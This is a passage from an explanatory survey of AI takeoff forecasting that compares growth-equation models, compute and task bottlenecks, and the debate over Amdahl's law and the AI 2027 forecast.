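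Both guesses are weak. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness is that it is hard to know how to ask about the human-only years. The coder's uplift of 5 was rounded down from 5.8, the product of several separate guesses, such as a gain of 1.2 to 2 from wasting less computing. When the pair multiplied guesses in the same way for the superhuman researcher, they got 417, which they thought was far too high. They used 25 instead, which two survey-based methods supported. They acknowledged that the 417 result also counts against their figure for the coder. If the coder's uplift were 2.5, the first step would take about 0.6 years instead of 0.4.

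The division is valid only because the two guesses refer to the same stage of research. Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues got this wrong in their model for the date of the superhuman coder. They assumed that if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast from then on, which ignores the easy improvements running out. In his extreme example, an AI with a million-fold uplift would make very little progress if software were already close to its limits, but it would speed things up enormously if brought back to today. The takeoff forecast avoids this mistake because the human-only years get longer from step to step.

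The forecasters allowed for this in the 19 years in the second row. They estimated that the total software research behind an AI as good as the company's median researcher would amount to about 10 years of work at the 2025 pace. They guessed that matching the best human researcher would take another 5, which would increase the total by half, from 10 to 15. They had defined the next step as twice as large as this one, so the total had to grow by half two more times, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 more years at the same pace. The result is very sensitive to the guess of 5. If they had guessed 10, the total would have doubled each time and the next step would have taken 60 years.

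### The growth equation

Behind this calculation is a rule that most takeoff models share. Software improves with the total amount of research people and AI have done so far, and it takes the same percentage increase in that total to get each further doubling of efficiency. The economist Charles Jones introduced the underlying equation in 1995 to explain technological progress in general, as Ord recounts. Applied to software, and without its constants, it is

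dA/dt = E × A^(1 − β)

A is software efficiency, and E is research effort, the amount of useful research a company does per month. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β were zero, constant effort would raise A by the same percentage every month. If β is above zero, the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain as A rises.

Now let Q be the research stock, the sum of all effort so far. Solving the equation, again without constants, gives

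A = Q^(1/β)

With β at 0.5, each tenfold gain in software efficiency requires multiplying accumulated research by about 3.2. A fixed staff adds the same amount of research each year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total, so progress slows. In Jones's account, technology kept improving at a steady rate because the number of people kept growing. AI companies have done something similar by hiring more researchers and buying more chips.

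Automation adds a new source of effort, since better software means better AI researchers or more of them. Modellers usually write this as

E = A^m

where m is the number of times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles. Replacing A with Q^(1/β) gives E = Q^(m/β). The exponent is the important number in most arguments about takeoff:

r = m/β

Effort is also the speed at which the stock grows, so the stock's percentage growth rate is E/Q, or Q^(r − 1). As research accumulates, this rate rises if r is above 1, stays the same if r is exactly 1, and falls if r is below 1. A tenfold gain in efficiency requires accumulated research to grow by β factors of ten, and it raises research effort by m factors of ten. Progress accelerates only if m exceeds β, which is when r is above 1.

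Eth and Davidson's r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. It is the special case in which doubling efficiency also doubles research effort. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), they compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown, and found that software had probably improved faster. In their model, this implies that r is above 1.

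Efficiency has no natural unit, so modellers can get different values of m and β without disagreeing about anything important. If one counts a new method as a tenfold gain and another counts it as a hundredfold gain, the second will get half the m and half the β, but the ratio r will be the same for both. Tadepalli makes this point about his own model, and it is why r is the right number to compare across models.

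### How long each doubling takes

The same equations give the timing. Because E = Q^r, research effort doubles when the stock grows by a factor of 2^(1/r). The following doubling starts from a stock that is larger by that factor, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much research. But the company is now doing research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes b times as long as the one before, where

b = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

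With r at 2, b is about 0.7, and each doubling takes 30% less time than the last. With r at 0.79, b is about 1.2 and each doubling takes 20% longer. Suppose the first doubling of research effort takes six months:

| Doubling | Months if b = 0.7 | Months if b = 1 | Months if b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 4.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| Third | 2.9 | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Fourth | 2.1 | 6.0 | 10.4 |
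| Fifth | 1.4 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| All five | about 17 | 30 | about 45 |

After five doublings, the company does 32 times as much research per month as when it started. If a takeoff needs no more than that, the totals in the two outer columns differ by a factor of less than three. If it needs ten doublings, the totals are about 19 months and 13 years. A forecaster therefore can't do much with b without knowing how many doublings lie between the start and end points, and the earlier sections don't give that number for their milestones.

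At b = 0.7, infinitely many doublings take a total of 20 months, at which point the equation's answer becomes infinite. However large r is, b never falls below 0.5, so each doubling takes at least half as long as the one before it, and all the doublings together take at least twice as long as the first. The AI Futures Project lists this minimum as a limitation of its model, though very fast takeoffs are still possible if the first doubling is short.

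The length of the first doubling matters as much as b. If it takes three months instead of six, every figure in the table halves. That length depends on how much faster research is going when the takeoff starts, which r doesn't measure.

### Counting workers

To use the equation, a modeller has to decide what counts as research effort once AI does the research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, base it on the number of AI workers. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They hold computing power constant, so only better software can increase the number of copies. Better software also makes each copy more capable, and they convert that gain into an equivalent number of extra copies. They count an improvement as one doubling of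 software if it helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

Doubling the number of workers doesn't double useful research, because workers duplicate some of each other's work and compete for the same chips to run experiments. With Davidson and Houlden's median values, m is 0.3 and β is 0.25. Doubling software then requires about 19% more accumulated research and raises research effort by about 23%, so progress accelerates slightly. Their median r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and the median makes b about 0.89.

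A loop this weak would not explain the fast takeoffs in their results, because most of the speed comes from the beginning. Their median guess is that software progress would jump to eight times its recent pace as soon as the AI workers started, with a range from 2 to 32. If the pace then stayed constant, a year would contain eight years of software progress. They credit software with half of recent AI progress and more computing with the rest, so they count this as four years of progress overall. They estimate about a 60% chance that three years of progress would fit into one year, which is less than this constant pace would produce, and about a 40% chance that three years would fit into four months.

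The value of r matters more for the extreme outcomes. To fit ten years of progress into one, software has to keep improving faster and faster for a long time, which doesn't happen in the median run. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a constant amount with every doubling of software, so that it reaches zero when software can't get any better. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach that limit, and progress then slows. They roughly estimate the chance of a faster takeoff than the median forecast behind *AI 2027* at about 20%, the same as their chance of ten years' progress in one. They call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

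### Research taste at the centre

The AI Futures Project considers the quality of research taste a much more natural unit than the number of parallel workers. In its model, research effort is research taste multiplied by experiment throughput, the rate at which the company can run experiments. If taste becomes five times as good, the company learns five times as much from experiments using the same amount of computing. Lifland told AXRP that a company with unlimited coding labour and no improvement in taste could write any code instantly, but would have the same chips and be no better at choosing what to run on them. He recalled that in the model such a company would speed up its software research about 15-fold, and after that more coders would add nothing. Better taste has a limit too, but Lifland expects it to be further away.

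A second reason is that measures of software progress may understate new abilities. Researchers usually measure this progress by how much less computing a new method needs to match an old result. Davidson and Houlden start from such measurements and double their estimate of r to allow for AI also becoming more capable. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already argued that doubling was too little. Their example was Magnus Carlsen, the chess champion, who could study chess for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs. If an older method can't achieve some abilities however much computing it uses, then converting those abilities into extra copies of an older AI understates them, perhaps by a great deal.

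The case for taste is good but not decisive. Researchers have measured efficiency gains for years, while estimates of how quickly AI's taste improves rest mostly on surveys and on how fast AI passed through the human range at other tasks. Taste and numbers are also harder to separate than they seem. When Kokotajlo and Lifland listed the ways a large population of AI researchers could speed up research, they guessed that numbers alone would improve taste by a factor of 2 to 8, presumably because many researchers can consider many more ideas before choosing one. They guessed a factor of only 1.5 to 5 for the AIs' better judgement. Davidson and Houlden's workers might therefore supply some of the taste that the AI Futures Project wants to model separately.

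In the AI Futures Model, better taste raises research effort, the effort adds to the research stock, and the larger stock makes software more efficient. The company then uses that software to train an AI with better taste on the same chips. For this last step, the modellers assume that every tenfold rise in effective compute moves an AI's taste up the human scale by the same number of standard deviations. Each standard deviation multiplies the value of the experiments it chooses by the same factor, so taste grows as a power of efficiency, just as the equation requires. (The model also has an upper limit on taste, which weakens the effect at very high levels.)

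Humans leave the loop gradually. AI replaces the researchers whose taste is worse than its own, and the company's taste is the average after those replacements. At first the AI replaces only the weakest researchers and the average hardly moves, but once the AI is better than everyone, the average rises as fast as the AI improves. The group calls this a "taste-only singularity" if taste alone, with no extra coding or computing, makes each doubling of uplift faster than the last. If the human effort used for comparison stays fixed, doubling uplift is the same as doubling research effort, so b applies directly.

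In December 2025, with Lifland's settings, the median run had no such singularity. Its m was 0.248 and its β 0.315, so making software ten times as efficient took about 2.1 times as much accumulated research but raised research effort through taste only about 1.8 times. That makes r about 0.79 and b about 1.2. The uncertainty around this median was large. In 38% of runs, successive doublings got faster from taste alone, and in 17% they sped up at least as much as the *AI 2027* forecast had assumed with its median settings, where b was about 0.7. The 17% figure rises to 35% among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, because the modellers had assumed that AI that improves quickly at coding also tends to improve quickly at taste.

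| Model | What drives research effort | r | b | Five doublings, if the first takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* forecast | Guesses about uplift and human-only time | about 2 | about 0.7 | 17 months |
| Davidson and Houlden, median values | AI workers, discounted for duplication and limited chips | 1.2 at the start | 0.89 at the start | 24 months if r stays at 1.2 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025, Lifland's median values | Research taste alone | 0.79 | 1.2 | 45 months |

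The first row is approximate. The text of the 2025 forecast gives r as about 4, but the AI Futures Project later found that the simulation used 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which puts b between 0.64 and 0.78. Most of the drop in r between the first row and the last came from a change in how fast AI's taste is assumed to improve. The 2025 forecast had never estimated this speed explicitly. For the new model, the group estimated it from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, and the result was slower than the old forecast implied.

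The last row covers only the loop through taste, so it doesn't imply that a takeoff would take 45 months. The AI Futures Model also includes growth in computing and AI coders that improve during the takeoff, and the median b shows how much these other parts have to contribute. In December, 43% of runs got from Automated Coder to superintelligence in under three years, but only 38% accelerated from taste alone, so some runs were fast without that acceleration.

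Whether progress accelerates or slows also depends on quite small differences of opinion. If β is still 0.315 and m rises in proportion to the higher estimates of research taste that Lifland adopted in August 2026, his r goes from 0.79 to about 0.91 and his b from 1.2 to 1.07. In the same update by Lifland and colleagues, Kokotajlo also took the best researcher's taste to be about four times the median's, but he put the rate at which AI's taste improves at 3, against Lifland's 2.3. The same calculation gives him an r of about 1.2 and a b of 0.9, so progress accelerates on his estimates and slows on Lifland's, even though they work on the same team and use the same model.

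If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 34 months at Lifland's new b and 24 months at Kokotajlo's. The pace of progress doesn't jump when r passes 1, so forecasters with an r of 0.95 and 1.05 make almost the same forecasts for the next few doublings, even though they disagree about whether there would be an intelligence explosion in the technical sense. Asking whether an explosion will happen, as much of the literature does, can therefore make small disagreements look large. The gap between an r of 0.8 and an r of 2 does matter, because it can separate a takeoff of a year or two from one of many years.

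### What the equation leaves open

The equation with a constant r describes a loop that keeps accelerating or keeps slowing down, and real research probably does neither. Most modellers expect r to fall as software improves, and a takeoff that starts with r above 1 could stop accelerating quickly or continue for a long time. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that r is probably near or below 1 once a modeller allows for experiments and data. If it started above 1, they expected it to drop below 1 before software had become ten times as efficient. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that r would likely stay significantly above 1. Eight months later, their own group's median estimate of r for the loop through taste was below 1, so the sceptics have had the better of the argument on this point so far.

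By the time AI can do all of the research, earlier systems that could do only part of it will already have found many of the easy improvements. Davidson and Houlden lowered their median r from 1.7 to 1.2 to account for this. They also ran a version that keeps the higher r but starts earlier, with AI help building up gradually. In that version, the chance of compressing three years of progress into one, their main result, barely changed, but the chance of compressing ten years into one rose from 17% to 32%.

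How long the acceleration lasts also depends on how far software is from its limits, and estimates of that distance are little more than guesses. Davidson and Houlden start from the amount of computation in a human's lifetime of learning, around 10^24 operations, and suppose that the first AI able to automate research takes about 10^28 to train. Matching the brain would then make training about 10,000 times as efficient. They multiply this by another 10^4 to 10^10 for gains beyond the brain's efficiency, such as from better learning material and algorithms that evolution could not have found. Allowing for uncertainty about the brain widens the total range to between 10^6 and 10^16. They admit that this is far beyond any gain on record. The largest they cite is a hundredfold improvement over three years in training a model like GPT-2.

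Other modellers have chosen very different limits. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, GATE's default limit on software efficiency is 10,000 times today's level, while the limit in Davidson's 2023 model is 10^12 times. If r starts at 1.2 and falls according to Davidson and Houlden's rule, a limit of 10^11 times the starting efficiency lets progress accelerate until software is about 70 times as efficient as at the start. With a limit of only 10,000 times the starting efficiency, acceleration ends before software has improved fivefold.

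Modellers write research effort as a power of efficiency because that form is easy to work with and covers both accelerating and slowing growth, but nobody has shown that research behaves this way. Ord examines what happens if the speed of progress is proportional to A × log(A) instead. Growth is then faster than exponential, but A stays finite at every date. Successive doublings of A could take 6, 3.5, 2.5, 1.9 and 1.6 months, or about 15.5 months in all. That is close to the 17 months for b = 0.7 in the earlier table, and it would be hard to tell the two equations apart from data on the first five doublings. For a forecaster who only needs the time to superintelligence, the choice between them matters little if superintelligence is about five doublings away, but a great deal if it is far beyond that.

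The hardest problem is that a single number stands for all research effort, so enough weak researchers always equal a strong one. Tadepalli avoids this by splitting r into two returns, one for how much AI labour the chips can supply and one for how much of the research AI can do at all. The lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates, so extra copies of an AI can't make up for an ability it lacks.

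Modelling taste separately answers part of this objection. In the taste-only loop the number of experiments is fixed, so growth in research effort can come only from choosing them better. But the AI Futures Model still multiplies taste by experiment throughput, so in the model a company with mediocre taste and ten times the throughput does as much research as one with ten times the taste. That may be close to the truth for routine tuning of a training method, where researchers can try many settings and keep the best, but no number of experiments would be enough to find an idea that nobody at the company would think to test.

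## Tasks and computing that can hold the loop back

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, but research takes several inputs: human or AI researchers, chips to run experiments, and data to train on. If these can't easily replace one another, the scarcest one limits progress. This is the strongest argument for a slow takeoff. However many AI researchers a company has, they will soon have written the code for every experiment its chips can run. After that, the company needs more chips, which take much longer to get than software.

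Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes how takeoff would last decades if computing held it back. AIs would get a little smarter, automate a little more of the economy, including chip factories, and use the result to get a little smarter again. The *AI 2027* forecasters object that smarter researchers use computing more efficiently, and that about half of AI's scaling since 2020 has come from better algorithms. Sceptics answer that finding better algorithms takes experiments, which also need chips. Both sides have a point, and which matters more depends on how well extra thinking can replace missing chips.

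### How easily one input replaces another

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing, a company minimizing its costs will use more computing per worker, and the elasticity is the percentage by which that ratio rises. The ratio rises only 0.5% if the elasticity is 0.5, because the two inputs are hard to swap, and 1.5% if the elasticity is 1.5.

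The same number determines how much research increases if only one input grows. The table shows how many times more research a company does if its labour grows and its computing stays fixed. It assumes that 1% more of either input initially adds about 0.5% to research.

| Elasticity | Labour up 100-fold | Labour up 10,000-fold | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 |
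| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 1.5 | 22 | 1,400 | no limit |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour almost doubles the speed of research, and adding more labour does almost nothing. At 1.5, the same increase makes research 22 times as fast. Most of the literature focuses on whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because below 1 there is always a ceiling. But a ceiling can be too high to matter. In the 0.9 row it is 512, which wouldn't constrain a forecaster who needs research to go 50 times faster, though reaching that speed would take an enormous amount of labour. The 15-fold limit on coding in the AI Futures Model is a ceiling of this kind.

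Kokotajlo and Lifland used informal polls to take computing into account in their takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*. They asked six AI safety researchers how fast their work would go with a tenth of the computing, and the median answer was 60% of the current speed. They lowered this to 40% for researchers at leading companies, whose work needs more chips. From that they estimated that if every researcher worked 30 times faster on the same chips, progress would be about 7 times faster.

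The 40% figure is weak evidence about much larger speedups. An elasticity of 1.5 with equal starting weights gives about 40%, and so does an elasticity of 0.5 if computing has a sixth of the weight instead of half. With 30 times the labour, the first gives a speedup of about 9 and the second about 5, on either side of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 7. With 1,000 times the labour, they give about 170 and 6. So researchers could all agree on the poll question and still hold assumptions under which takeoff takes anywhere from months to many years.

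### What companies have bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from the choices of AI companies. They collected 27 observations, each of one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of computing and the amount of computing used for research. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If computing replaces labour easily, companies should have responded by using far more of it per employee.

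In the first version of the estimate, computing per employee rose about 2.6% for every 1% rise in wages relative to the price of computing. With an elasticity of 2.58, labour and computing looked easy to substitute for each other.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw computing. Companies with larger models need larger experiments, since a method that works for a small model may be bad for a big one. So Whitfill and Wu divided research computing by the computing used for training, which gives the number of experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that no amount of extra labour makes up for a missing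 experiment.

The two versions have opposite implications for an explosion through software alone. If the elasticity is above 1, progress can accelerate as long as the returns to software research are high enough (the usual condition on r). If it is below 1, progress accelerates without end only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. In that case a fixed staff of humans would eventually cause an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

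Better software doesn't relieve the shortage in the second version. If a company doubles its software efficiency, an experiment of a given effective size needs half as many chips, but the company's largest model also becomes effectively twice as large, so the company can run no more experiments at the size of its largest model than before. Learning more from small tests would help. If researchers could predict a large model's behaviour from a test a thousandth of its size, they could run a thousand times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, but an AI with better research taste might improve it. Their second version therefore leaves out the mechanism that the AI Futures Project considers most important.

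Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much computing went into research, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They acknowledge that this assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The problem may be worse than they suggest. Their second calculation controls for training computing, and if research computing is always a third of that, it has no variation left to explain. The estimate then depends entirely on how headcount changed, and their headcounts don't separate researchers from operations staff.

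The first estimate uses better data but may not measure substitution. Companies used more computing per employee largely because they had found that bigger models were better, and they might have done much the same if chips had stayed expensive. A forecaster who was unsure whether the elasticity was above 1 should probably still be unsure after reading the paper.

### Two conditions that must both hold

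Whitfill and Wu assume AI that can fully replace a human researcher. A takeoff measured from Automated Coder starts earlier, when AI can do only some of the research. The economist Benjamin Jones writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The October 2026 model of an intelligence explosion by Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, uses much the same factors.

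In the model, AI research consists of many tasks, and a company has a fixed number of human researchers and a fixed amount of computing for running AIs. Humans can do every task. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of computing. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, so doing much more of one task can't make up for neglecting another. The company assigns people and AIs to tasks to produce the most research. The research improves the technology, which makes AI more efficient and reduces the share of tasks that only humans can do.

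Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to run AIs that do the work of 1,000 more. If AI learns to do more tasks but gets no cheaper to run, the company can never do more research than 2,000 people could, because the same AI workforce is spread over more tasks. Suppose instead that AI becomes almost free to run but can do only half of the tasks. With an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's baseline, research can't exceed about six times what the 1,000 humans would do alone, because only they can do the other half. Economists call this second problem a Baumol effect.

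An explosion therefore requires two returns to be above 1:

Efficiency returns = λη/β

Capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

When the technology level rises 1%, efficiency rises η% and the human-only share of tasks shrinks μ%. λ discounts research effort for duplicated work, σ is the elasticity between tasks, and β is again how quickly improvements get harder to find. The first ratio is r applied to the cost of running AI. The second compares how fast the ceiling on research rises with how fast research gets harder. In the long run, the lower ratio determines whether progress accelerates.

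In this model, AI never does all of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough. The model is therefore useful for the period before full automation, but Tadepalli says it is unsuited to the period afterwards.

He estimates the two returns from six inputs. The first three appear here as yearly multiples:

| Input | Baseline | Range |
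|---|---|---|
| Growth in AI efficiency on a fixed task | 2.5 times a year | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4 times a year | 1.9 to 3.2 |
| Growth in AI's time horizon | 6.9 times a year | 4.8 to 10.6 |
| Share of time-horizon growth due to software | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 |
| Tail index of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 |

On a logarithmic scale, AI's efficiency has grown 1.07 times as fast as research staff, so the efficiency returns are 1.07. Each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is above the minimum of 2 needed to keep progress accelerating.

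Capability is harder to estimate because nobody outside the companies has a list of all the tasks in AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons instead. He assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and none that is longer, so the share it can automate depends on how much research work consists of long tasks, which the tail index measures. With an index of 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans could do before. He then counts only the horizon growth that came from better software, because the model holds computing fixed. This gives capability returns of 3.45, far above the threshold.

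The tail index comes from 96 METR tasks that people completed under timed conditions. Only 15 took longer than four hours, and none took longer than about 18, while a real research project can take months. If long projects make up more of the work than these tasks suggest, AI has further to go. Fitting the tasks longer than one hour, instead of those longer than four, gives an index of 0.52, which would cut the capability returns to about 1.4. The assumption that AI fails only because a task is long is also crude, since a short task can require an unusual insight.

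Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of inputs from these ranges. The efficiency returns were above 1 in 56% of draws, the capability returns in 85%, and both in 49%. Only the capability returns were above 1 in 37% of draws, only the efficiency returns in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws, so it is more likely to be the bottleneck.

He also calculated how much of the uncertainty would disappear if researchers learned one input exactly. Knowing how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45% of it, and knowing all five other inputs would remove 24%, with the rest coming from combinations of inputs. None of the draws with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth exploded, while 85% of those with the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of this growth differ by a factor of ten, so the result depends heavily on which estimates Tadepalli includes and how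 he weights them.

This is one reason he denies that 49% is the probability of an explosion. It is the share of draws that met both conditions, from ranges he chose to cover the published evidence. Most of that evidence is noisy, comes from different periods and describes past AI development, when computing and staff were growing quickly. Even someone who accepted every equation in the model couldn't get a precise probability from such data.

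He also leaves out two of the main uses of computing, training new models and running experiments. Chips in his model only run AI workers, though he calls experiments one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. An explosion that the model predicts could therefore run out of chips in practice. The model could also understate the chance of an explosion. It treats an AI that is better than any human at choosing research directions only as a more efficient worker on that task, so it can't produce the explosion through superhuman research taste that the AI Futures Project emphasises.

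Tadepalli's returns and the rule for successive doublings give a rough time for five doublings of research effort. If the first doubling takes six months and the lower of the two returns applies from the start, five doublings take about 27 months at a return of 1.07 and about 30 months at 0.99, the median of the lower return across his draws. Over his 95% range, from 0.44 to 2.21, the time falls from almost 29 years to 16 months. That spread is more informative to a forecaster than the 49%, and it is so wide that the model does little to favour either a short or a long takeoff.

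### Ideas out of reach

In Tadepalli's model, AI eventually does each task as well as a person, at some price. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) instead assumes that a given AI cannot make some discoveries, however many copies a company runs. It represents the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. People pick slowly but can reach the whole tree, while AI agents pick quickly and cheaply but reach only the lower branches.

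Suppose agents can reach 40% of the apples on a tree and pick them ten times as fast as people for the same money. If a company spends enough on agents to pick about 38% of the apples, spending the same amount again gets it only another 2%. The company does best to use agents first and switch back to people when the next dollar spent on either would bring the same return. From then on, people pick the same proportion of the remaining apples per month as they did before, so the agents have given the company a one-time gain without making it permanently faster.

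In most other takeoff models, better AI produces a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty, both at METR, attribute the difference to how those models represent knowledge. You can't tell from a single number for software efficiency whether a company made the easy improvements or the hard ones, which strongly affects what the next AI can find. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, one agent may be worth a week or a month of a professional's time, but two agents aren't worth two weeks or two months. Modellers who treat AI workers as extra human researchers would therefore overestimate how much those workers contribute.

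The evidence is from early 2026. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, competitors cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes over 77 successive records. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21% in a single step. Two of the records that AI contributed to saved about 1.2% and 0.9%, through routine changes such as replacing slow code with faster library functions. In another test, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent tune a small model for about two days. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together gave a gain of roughly 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he did not consider them novel research.

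Agents are much better now, which the model allows for. Each new generation can reach higher, so it brings another burst of progress. If generations follow each other quickly, the bursts run together and look like steady acceleration. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by autumn 2026 therefore fits both the apple-picking model and the usual kind. If progress fell back towards its old rate during a long gap between AI generations, that would favour Cunningham and Shetty's model.

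The model can also produce an explosion. If agents work on AI research, the improvements they find extend the next generation's reach. The explosion continues without people as long as each extension brings enough new improvements within reach to produce a larger extension next time. Whether it does depends on how many undiscovered improvements lie just beyond the agents' current reach. The acceleration could therefore start, stop where improvements are sparse, and resume after people or a larger training run got past that stretch. A constant r can't represent such a pause. Cunningham and Shetty call this part a proof of concept and give no dates or quantities for real AI systems.

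Cunningham and Shetty also assume that progress depends only on thinking, and say that in practice the need for computing to run experiments could slow it down. Tadepalli criticises their model for treating AI labour as abundant, which ignores the cost of running it. Together, the three models in this section cover most of the possible bottlenecks, but each leaves some out. Whitfill and Wu include experiments but assume that AI can replace any researcher. Tadepalli includes the cost of AI labour and the tasks AI can't do, but not experiments. Cunningham and Shetty include ideas that are out of AI's reach, but neither experiments nor the cost of AI labour. These bottlenecks seem likely to occur together, in which case each model probably overestimates the speed of progress.

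### The bet against Amdahl's law

The best-known version of the bottleneck objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits the speed of the whole. If AI does 95% of the work instantly and the other 5% takes as long as before, the job goes only 20 times faster. Steve Newman (2025), in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, used this to criticize the *AI 2027* takeoff forecast, in which AI speeds up research 5-fold at the start and 2,000-fold by superintelligence. For a 2,000-fold speedup, the work that stays at human speed can be at most 0.05% of the original total, or one hour of a researcher's 2,000-hour working year.

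Newman, who blogs about AI, thought such a small remainder was unlikely. Besides designing experiments and writing code, companies building a new model also collect and clean data, design evaluations, manage training runs and check for safety. He expected this list to grow as models spread to fields like law and medicine. Some of these activities would be harder to automate than others.

Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated part of this. They imagined an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but doesn't speed up coding, which takes half of the researchers' time. The total gain can still be well above the factor of two that Amdahl's law seems to allow, because each experiment produces more progress when it is much better chosen. Newman accepted that this could work for two activities whose effects multiply. He didn't think it would hold for the dozens of very different activities in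 AI research, many of which can't compensate for each other.

The effect of leaving a small share of tasks unautomated again depends on the elasticity between tasks. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero in Tadepalli's model, where automating 95% of tasks limits the speedup to 20-fold. With his baseline of 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, the limit is about 2,200-fold. A 2,000-fold speedup therefore needs only about 95% of tasks automated, compared with 99.95% under Amdahl's law. Tadepalli notes that nobody has estimated this elasticity for AI research, and he borrows his baseline from GATE. The elasticity accounts for only about 2% of his uncertainty over whether an explosion happens, since the capability condition usually holds by a wide margin. But it could greatly affect how fast the explosion goes while people still have work to do.

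In the discussion that followed, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that Newman had misread the milestones. A superhuman AI researcher in *AI 2027* has to outperform humans at whatever would otherwise hold the research back, not just at the things that people with the job title "AI researcher" do. Once it exists, by definition no important step still goes at human speed. Greenblatt compared this to pure mathematics. If someone made a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians and ran them all at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect mathematics to advance more than 1,000 times faster, because the copies could do anything the originals could.

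Lifland agreed with Greenblatt and said the forecast had already taken these bottlenecks into account. He also expected AI's abilities to be less uneven than Newman did. Newman thought AI would master coding long before fuzzier work, because it is easy to check whether code runs. Lifland replied that a coding project that takes a person months produces few checkable results along the way, so training AI to do it is about as hard as training it for fuzzier work. An AI that could manage such projects would probably be good at much else.

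Newman (2025) largely accepted the point about definitions. In *Updates from Comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he withdrew his claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone, and said he might instead expect the milestones to take longer to reach. A demanding definition moves the slow tasks from after the milestone to before it. If takeoff is measured from the superhuman coder, the time spent on those tasks before later milestones is still part of the takeoff.

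The forecast estimates that the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would take four years of human work, which AI shortens to about five months. If the awkward tasks raise that to 20 years of human work, the same uplift shortens it to two years. A takeoff measured from the superhuman researcher excludes this delay, so a forecaster can make the bottleneck objection look much weaker by choosing that later starting point.

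An AI researcher that meets Greenblatt's definition is better than any human at every task, but it still has to wait for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips. Greenblatt agreed that this was the important question. He thought much better taste and flawless execution could make a fixed amount of computing over 100 times more useful. He reasoned that the median employee at an AI company is probably ten times worse at using computing than the best one. An AI ahead of the best employee by twice that gap, or two factors of ten, would be 100 times better than that employee. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that the best possible experiment selection is at least 1,000 times better than the top human's. They had seen no sign of diminishing returns at the top of the human range, which is some evidence for their assumption, but it can't show how far above that range the gains continue.

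Newman became less sure of himself but still found the largest speedups hard to believe, which he admitted could be a failure of his intuition. He was most doubtful about progress on messy tasks with no clear measure of success, and about whether a company could go so much faster with roughly the same supply of chips, human experts and real-world data. Lifland had left data collection out of the forecast's definition of AI research because he thought it should be treated separately, so Newman's doubt about data remains even if Greenblatt is right about everything else.

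### What would answer the objection

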